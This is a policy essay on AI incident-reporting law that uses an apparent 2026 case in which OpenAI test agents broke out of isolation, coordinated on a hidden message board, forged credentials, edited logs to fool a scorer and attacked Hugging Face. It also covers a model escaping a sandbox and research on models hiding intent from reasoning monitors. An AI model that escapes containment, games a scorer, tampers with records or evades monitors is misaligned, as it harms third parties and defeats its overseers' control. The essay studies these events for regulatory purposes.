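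New York and Illinois make it easier for officials to ask questions. Large developers must register there and name three contacts for government inquiries, much as a breached company in Alabama must name one. They must also pay a share of the cost of running the law, so the offices' budgets don't depend entirely on the legislature. SB 53 requires neither. A named contact can decline to say anything useful, but a company that expects to deal with the same office for years has some reason to cooperate.

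New York is still building its office. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the first full-time employee was appointed only in September. The office opened its portal for registering developers on November 10, according to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce AI law (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026). The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. Once it has the staff, the office should be better prepared than an emergency-response agency to press a company for details.

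Fines won't do much to improve the content of a report. In all three states the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to report an incident or fails to transmit a "compliant document". A bare statement with every required item is probably compliant, so the developer would owe no penalty. The penalties apply only to large developers. A company that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year has the same duty to report, but these sections set no fine if it fails to report.

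The fines are also small. Before New York's law took effect, the legislature cut both of its maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster. A first violation could originally have cost a developer $10 million, and a later one $30 million. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a developer worried about a lawsuit over several deaths considered only the fine, it might expect to pay less by reporting late than by reporting candidly.

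The EU has stronger tools for general-purpose models. The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers for incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million. If a developer that hadn't signed the code sent a one-line report, it could face detailed questions that it couldn't safely ignore, but the Commission would first have to decide to ask them.

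LawAI, commenting on recent failures to contain AI agents, calls for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents". The American laws require reports but don't include a power to investigate the incidents reported. State attorneys general can use their general powers to investigate suspected violations, but a developer that filed a brief and accurate report hasn't obviously violated anything.

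*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, gives the most detailed advice on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence while AI is changing too fast for settled rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks what they disclose. Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices, including how the state sorts through information about incidents, to shape its approach for years.

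Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to "ensure that sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government", which suggests that four items are not enough. The government can't verify a company's account of an incident if the account is a single sentence, and SB 53 gives Cal OES little else to check it against. Singer and colleagues also expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. If they are right, officials will have less time to call each developer for the missing facts, so the questions on the form will matter more.

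Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES. The office could start by adding five more boxes to its own portal, for the name of the model, the date of discovery, the number of people harmed, the suspected cause and the date of the next update. Some developers might leave them blank, but an official would at least know what to ask about.

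## Which AI events must be reported: the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Better questions on California's form will help only when a developer has to fill it in. People who receive a vague breach letter at least learn that a breach happened. California's breach law applies once an intruder has acquired certain personal data, even if nobody has suffered harm. SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires developers to report an incident only after it has injured someone or done enormous damage.

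In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California officials took the view that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

### Who noticed the attack, and who published what

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, a model has to break into a piece of software and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full ability. It tried to isolate each agent (a copy of a model working through a task by itself) from the internet and from the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents nevertheless swapped information on an improvised message board, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for help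 with the test. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI realized that OpenAI was the source. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of July 13 and told the public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its network on July 19, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its models' role on July 21.

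Fuller accounts took longer. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on August 26. The same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

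METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the attack as much larger than previously believed.

OpenAI also disclosed in August that the trouble had started in May, when agents in training runs found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff cut off the agents' access and rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

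### Whether SB 53 required a report

The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

1. **Tampering with a model:** unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
2. **Catastrophe:** "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
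3. **Loss of control:** "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
4. **Deception:** a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show materially increased catastrophic risk.

The tampering clause doesn't fit, since neither company has reported any injury.

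The catastrophe clause fits the agents' conduct much better than the harm they did. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct, and the attack matches two of them, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The law includes intangible property, so stolen data could count toward the $1 billion, but neither company has reported losses close to that.

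OpenAI may well have lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, and in its August account the company treats the attack as a warning about "loss-of-control incidents". But a developer must report a loss of control only if it injures at least one person. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan seemed to combine two clauses when she told a hearing on August 10 that loss of control had to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars of damage (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). At the same hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI declined to classify the attack legally while the company was still investigating.

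Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Snow said the state had learned of this and similar incidents through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation". Snow didn't explain which part of the definition the attack didn't meet. It could have been the amount of computing used to train the model, since SB 53 covers only frontier models. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, but that doesn't establish whether its training used enough computing for the law to apply.

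### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

Some press summaries leave out the deception clause, although it is the one most likely to cover the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that developers must disclose only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It adds that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exclusion appears only in the deception clause. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, mentions deception but applies the exclusion to deaths and injuries as well. Because the exclusion is limited to deception, a developer could still have to report a loss of control if a model injured somebody during an evaluation.

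METR found fairly direct evidence of deception. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They looked for ways to edit or delete those records, and some made a record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such alterations, all small.

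It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI "to subvert" its controls or monitoring, because they were trying to fool a scorer rather than hide from the security team. But the scorer and the records both belonged to OpenAI, and altered records make agents harder to monitor. The agents also forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's systems, which goes well beyond cheating on a test.

Whether the exclusion for evaluations applies is also arguable. "This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, and on that reading the exclusion doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit attacks on the software it supplied. OpenAI could reply that, as it wrote in its July post, the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and that getting around controls is a large part of hacking.

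An earlier test at Anthropic fits the exclusion better. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then built a route to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape, but the additional step is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents had also evaded its restrictions in May and June during training, which isn't an evaluation, but the published accounts contain less evidence of deception from those months.

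Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. It also found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. This finding is reassuring about OpenAI's public products, but the definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's internal work.

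The argument that OpenAI had to report the attack was therefore reasonable but not conclusive. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR published its findings on altered records. Cal OES was exchanging information with OpenAI and may already have known about them, but Snow didn't mention the deception clause.

The deadline would also have been awkward for OpenAI. If its 15 days ran from July 19, it had to report by August 3, and METR's researchers first arrived at its offices on July 29. A developer that has to decide within two weeks whether its models deceived it may not have read most of the evidence by then. New York's 72-hour deadline could leave even less time.

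### The European definition

The EU AI Act has a broader definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

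This definition doesn't require 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, so an official could argue that the attack did serious harm to property. A leak of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but in its first post, Hugging Face confirmed access only to some internal datasets and credentials. Nobody has so far reported that the attack irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

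An event can meet the definition without having to be reported. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems on the EU market, but OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI's duties as a provider of general-purpose models are more relevant, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

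The EU code that OpenAI has signed comes closest to covering the attack. It sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI could still argue that the code didn't apply to an internal test. If OpenAI did send a report to the EU's AI Office, the public wouldn't necessarily know.

### What the form would have captured

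Suppose OpenAI had decided that the deception clause applied. It could have answered the four questions on California's form like this (the answers are invented):

- **Date:** July 11, 2026.
- **Why it qualifies:** Our models used deceptive techniques to subvert our controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and showed materially increased catastrophic risk.
- **Description:** During an internal cybersecurity test, our models left their test environment and gained unauthorized access to another company's systems.
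- **Internal use:** Yes.

This would probably comply. But an official who read it wouldn't learn that the victim was Hugging Face, that 700 agents took part, or that the first signs appeared in May. The two companies voluntarily disclosed far more than this.

| Question | Minimal form | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI, by August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | One date and one sentence | An AI system broke in and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend | A dated timeline from May 12 to July 19 |
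| Why did it happen? | Nothing | The weaknesses in its own systems, but not whose model was responsible | Four patterns of model behavior, and safeguards that OpenAI hadn't applied to the test |
| How much harm did it do? | Nothing beyond the legal wording | Access to some internal datasets and credentials, with customer data still under review | Limited private data taken from Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services accessed |
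| What has the company changed? | Nothing | Closed the way in, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials | More isolation and monitoring, and a pause in some training |
| Could it happen again? | Nothing | A warning that AI-driven attacks are no longer theoretical | A warning that other developers' models will soon be as capable |

Hugging Face's post was also better than most breach notices. It came out within days and described how the intruder got in, which few notices now do. Yet California's breach law may not have required Hugging Face to notify anyone, because the company hadn't established that the intruder took personal data. On the facts known in mid-July, neither the breach law nor the AI law clearly required anyone to tell the public about the attack.

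Kyla Guru of Anthropic, another AI developer, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs in response to news of the incident. It found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems after a testing partner left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic then stopped running tests with open internet access.

OpenAI hadn't published its technical report by then, so a short public account had been enough to make a competitor check its own tests. A four-item report could have contained the same information, but Cal OES would have kept it confidential. Even state lawmakers may receive reports with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

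### What voluntary disclosure left out

OpenAI's account is evidence against the forecast that AI developers will always write as little as they can. But staying silent would have been difficult, because by the time OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, Hugging Face had announced it, called in outside investigators and reported it to law enforcement. Fortune also reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to publish more. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack.

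A later report gives some reason for doubt. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could look only at events between June 26 and July 13. The team's scope excluded how OpenAI had investigated the attack and what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the team's report except the basic terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

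METR's staff acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some decisions in drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, and METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Still, investigators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be gentle that a regulator with legal powers wouldn't have.

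What OpenAI's managers knew between May and July is therefore still largely unclear. OpenAI admits that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the outside report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". The state attorney general has opened an investigation, which may uncover more.

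One well-documented case also can't show how often such incidents happen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents since July. OpenAI has also described incidents during tests by outside partners, including one in which a badly configured test environment let models reach the public internet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, may not have looked for them, or may have kept quiet about them.

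### Where to set the threshold

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. If it did, officials might struggle to find the important reports. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools more and more often. Requiring a report for every such event could produce more reports than a small office could read. Broad triggers may also cause problems in breach law, where Kesari estimates that identity theft rises when companies must disclose even low-risk breaches.

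A broad reporting rule could also discourage testing. Developers run dangerous tests to learn what their models can do before outsiders get access to them. If developers had to report every alarming result to the state, they might choose easier tests or examine the results less closely. Lindsay told the hearing that the lesson of the attack was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but untested models probably would be worse.

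Supporters of a wider trigger can point to the findings in SB 53, where the legislature called for authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Yet three of the four clauses apply only after somebody has suffered harm. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If the law had required OpenAI to report that, or the outage in July, an official could have asked the company what it had changed before restarting its tests.

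That argument holds only if OpenAI would have recognized the early signs as reportable. The leaders who handled the outage didn't understand those signs, so a wider trigger might have achieved nothing without better monitoring. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

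A compromise would be to require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorized access to somebody else's systems. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases, but not an agent that only searches for hidden files. As in breach law, a report would be required even if nobody was hurt. Developers would also not have to judge whether there was "materially increased catastrophic risk".

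Such a rule would miss escapes that stay inside the developer's own network, as much of the activity in May and June apparently did. Developers could report these in a periodic summary. SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A count of containment failures would be a modest addition. METR similarly recommends tracking all such incidents systematically and investigating the worst in depth.

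State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has become more critical of what it covers. In July, he told KQED that the law was "meaningful and impactful", though unfinished. In September, he told Mission Local that the attack "would have been covered by SB 1047", his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Wiener's claim is plausible because SB 1047 covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These included a model acting autonomously in ways its user hadn't requested. But a critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something similarly grave, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack made one more likely. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

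On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

Their advice contributed to a report that the state released on November 18. The release followed what the governor's office called "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited outside platforms. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends expanding incident reporting, requiring independent safety testing, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown.

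The governor's summary doesn't specify which additional events developers would have to report, and SB 53's definition applies until lawmakers change it. If they broaden the definition but keep the four-item form, Cal OES will hear about more incidents but may not learn why they happened.

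## How an AI incident differs from a data breach

A developer may be unable to explain why its model did something, however good the reporting form is. This is one of several differences between an AI incident and a data breach. Some should make AI incident reports vaguer than breach notices, and others should make them better.

### What happened, and why the model did it

Investigators examining a data breach look for how the thief got in, such as through a stolen password or an unpatched server. Once they know that, they can usually stop, because no one needs to explain why the thief wanted the data.

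When a model misbehaves, investigators need to know what it did and why. They can usually tell what it did from logs, but the logs may not be enough to determine why.

The logs of the attack on Hugging Face were very good. Hugging Face traced roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Few breach investigators have such a full record, and intruders almost never write down their reasoning as they work.

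Reading the record was harder because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so METR had AI agents do most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of them summarized how an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case of the reading agents lying, though it isn't confident that it would have noticed. A small state office would have to rely on similar tools or on the developer's summary.

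In July, METR proposed that investigators of an AI incident should try to trace the model's behavior to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, they would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data to see whether the behavior changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, while New York will allow 72 hours for a report.

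METR's investigation of the attack didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, because OpenAI had ruled out those questions. METR also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

METR did identify some conditions that contributed to the incident. The hacking test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. One researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That training might explain why they took assignments from strangers on a message board, but it was also outside METR's scope. Other developers could use the first finding immediately by removing impossible tasks from their own tests, but it doesn't explain why a model given an impossible task would attack another company instead of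 giving up.

An AI developer that reports an unknown cause is therefore more likely to be telling the truth than a breached company is, though a false claim would also be harder to detect. A breached company looks evasive if it is still "investigating" after a year, but a developer could honestly say so for much longer.

This excuse applies to only part of a report, however. A developer with decent logs can supply most of the root cause analysis described in the European code of practice, such as which safeguard failed, even if it can't explain the model's behavior. If an incident happened partly because nobody had switched on a monitor, another developer can act on that information.

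### Whether a model's written reasoning explains its actions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this may not solve the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were open about wanting to tamper with their own records. At least 20% of those METR studied expressed clear interest in doing so, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

But a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

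Those models are now old, and using a hint requires much less thought than hacking a company. A model could hardly plan an attack over several days without writing down some of the plan. For investigators, written reasoning is probably more reliable evidence of how a model carried out a complicated action than of what led it to act.

Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read the first model's reasoning, and the researchers penalized the first model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The first model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning but went on cheating, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the cheating was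 declining. Baker and colleagues recommend against applying strong training pressure of this kind to written reasoning.

An incident report about that model might give officials a sincere but wrong explanation, because the developer had trusted the model's own account. To judge the report, officials would need to know whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The American laws don't require developers to disclose that, and the European code doesn't list it. METR suggests that the agents in the Hugging Face attack may have reasoned so openly because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, their reasoning was good evidence partly because of a training policy that other developers might not follow.

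Recreating an incident in a test may not settle the matter either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model might therefore behave better in the test than it did in the original incident.

### What the developer has to lose

A breached company is partly a victim, and its letter can truthfully attribute the breach to "an unauthorized actor", which shifts some of the blame to a criminal. An AI developer often has nobody else to blame, because it is reporting what its own product did. That gives it a stronger reason to be vague about the cause, in addition to the fear of lawsuits that already affects breach letters.

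Some AI incidents have an outside culprit, such as a customer who uses a model to write malware or a thief who steals a model. Developers will probably explain these incidents more fully than others. If California's first reports are detailed about malicious users and vague about everything else, the most likely reason would be that developers are avoiding blame.

Developers can also benefit from describing an incident, because an account of a model escaping from a test can show how capable the model is. A breached company gains nothing from describing how easily a thief got in. A developer may therefore be fairly willing to describe what its model did, but much less willing to describe the safeguard it had left off.

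Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. A competitor seldom gains anything from learning how a breach happened, for example that an employee fell for a phishing email. But the explanation for a model's behavior may lie in how the developer trained it, which is among the developer's most closely guarded secrets. OpenAI removed some context about the main model's training and use from METR's public report. It also limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had over a hundred.

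Confidential filing should help more with this problem than with lawsuits, because a developer has less reason to hide training details from an official who can't publish them. But other developers who could use the explanation still wouldn't see it.

### How to measure the harm, and who can act on it

Breach notices have a common unit, the number of people affected. They also list the types of data exposed, so a researcher can compare a hospital's breach with a bank's. The count is crude, since a million email addresses may matter less than a thousand medical records, but it is easy to report, and companies kept reporting it even as fewer notices gave the cause of the breach.

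AI developers have no equivalent measure. The Hugging Face attack produced many counts, including of agents, messages and actions, but none of them measures harm. It is also unclear how an official should compare a stolen dataset with an injury, or with an escape that could have caused damage but didn't.

More broadly, developers don't describe risk in any standard way. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) also argues that companies don't make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Incident reports written in that style would be hard to combine or compare, even if each one were candid. This matters more to researchers than to an official who is reading one report and can call the developer.

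The two documents also have different readers. A customer can act on a breach letter that doesn't explain the breach. But once an emergency is over, an authority can do little with an AI incident report that doesn't give the cause, because it can't tell whether to warn other developers, ask for a model to be withdrawn, or do nothing.

Omitting the cause is therefore a worse failure in an AI incident report than in a breach notice. But a developer writing to specialists can leave out the pages of consumer advice that fill breach letters, and can use technical terms, which are often the shortest way to be precise.

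### A few developers and many copies of each model

An AI regulator could probably question every frontier developer, whereas no attorney general could question every company that reports a breach. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which roughly indicates how many developers a regulator would deal with. One official could get to know all of them, notice which ones write the least detailed reports, and ask each for what is missing.

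This is perhaps the best reason to expect AI reports to improve on breach notices, but it depends on officials actually asking. The small numbers also make it harder for everyone else to learn what happened, because an anonymous public summary has to leave out almost anything specific.

Having few reports also makes it hard to tell whether they are getting worse. With thousands of breach notices to count, researchers could see that the notices were becoming vaguer. If California received four AI reports one year and six the next, a drop in the share that included a cause could easily be due to chance.

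Each AI incident may have wider consequences, however, because one model's fault can reappear wherever the model runs. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and over 90% of them joined the attack. Nearly all the attackers were copies of the same unreleased model, so it isn't surprising that they behaved alike. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, although OpenAI had switched off the model's cybersecurity filters for the test.

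A fault may not be confined to one developer either. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

Breaches can spread in a similar way when many companies use the same flawed software. The usual remedy is a patch, which they can install without a long explanation. An AI developer can likewise change a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Those people need to know what the fault is and when it appears.

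Recurrence therefore makes a specific report more valuable and gives a regulator a better reason to insist on one. But the developer is no more willing to write it, because admitting to a fault in its main model warns all its customers, whereas a company that admits to a bad password reveals only one embarrassing mistake.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Few outsiders can check a breach letter before it goes out. The forensic investigators who know the most about a breach usually work under the company's lawyers. In late 2026, two AI developers began letting in outside evaluators who could publish their findings.

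Anthropic went first, giving a METR team in October what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Some evidence about safety would help criminals or competitors if Anthropic published it, so evaluators are meant to study it privately and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto publication.

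The ban on vetoes is new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the review entirely. Anthropic didn't block it or redact anything, but the reviewers saw only the company's internal report, not the evidence behind it.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organizations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are nonprofit or independent groups that test AI models, while Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

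The terms vary, for example between METR's recent study at Anthropic and two of the OpenAI pilots. Details of the Apollo pilot come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and those of the Transluce pilot from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
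|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Extensive internal data, including a private risk report | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
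| What the evaluator can still disclose | That redactions happened, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

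The restriction on internal-only models matters for incidents because an internal-only model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce discovered a similar problem in such a model, it couldn't tell the public. It would give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the agreement, as Transluce describes it, doesn't provide for sending them to a regulator.

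Critics argue that OpenAI's program is much weaker than the company promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

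Access to staff would be particularly useful to evaluators trying to learn about incidents. One team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' behavior in May, weeks before the security staff understood it, and an evaluator who could talk freely to employees might have heard about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the attack because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

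Evaluators can also find incidents that a developer would otherwise miss and so never report. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week tests of developers' systems for monitoring their own agents, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October. Both tests revealed new weaknesses.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

None of these evaluators is responsible for checking the incident reports that a developer sends to a state. The closest example is METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are.

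In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed part of the report in May and found that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

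The August report raised a subtler problem. Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for when AI makes the company's progress about twice as fast as before. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

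The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading because most readers would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. Anthropic had some grounds for caution, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold.

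Breach letters mislead in much the same way when a company writes that it has "no evidence of misuse". Expert review didn't prevent this in Anthropic's case. METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports for most of a year, so Anthropic had good reason to expect scrutiny, but it still chose the more comfortable wording. METR was able to correct the record about three months later.

METR could do that only because it had the private report and other internal data. Someone with just the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. An official at Cal OES with a four-item incident report would be in much the same position. Expert review of the reports is therefore not enough unless the experts can also see the evidence.

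The public received the correction without most of the grounds for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. People can rarely learn that from breach letters.

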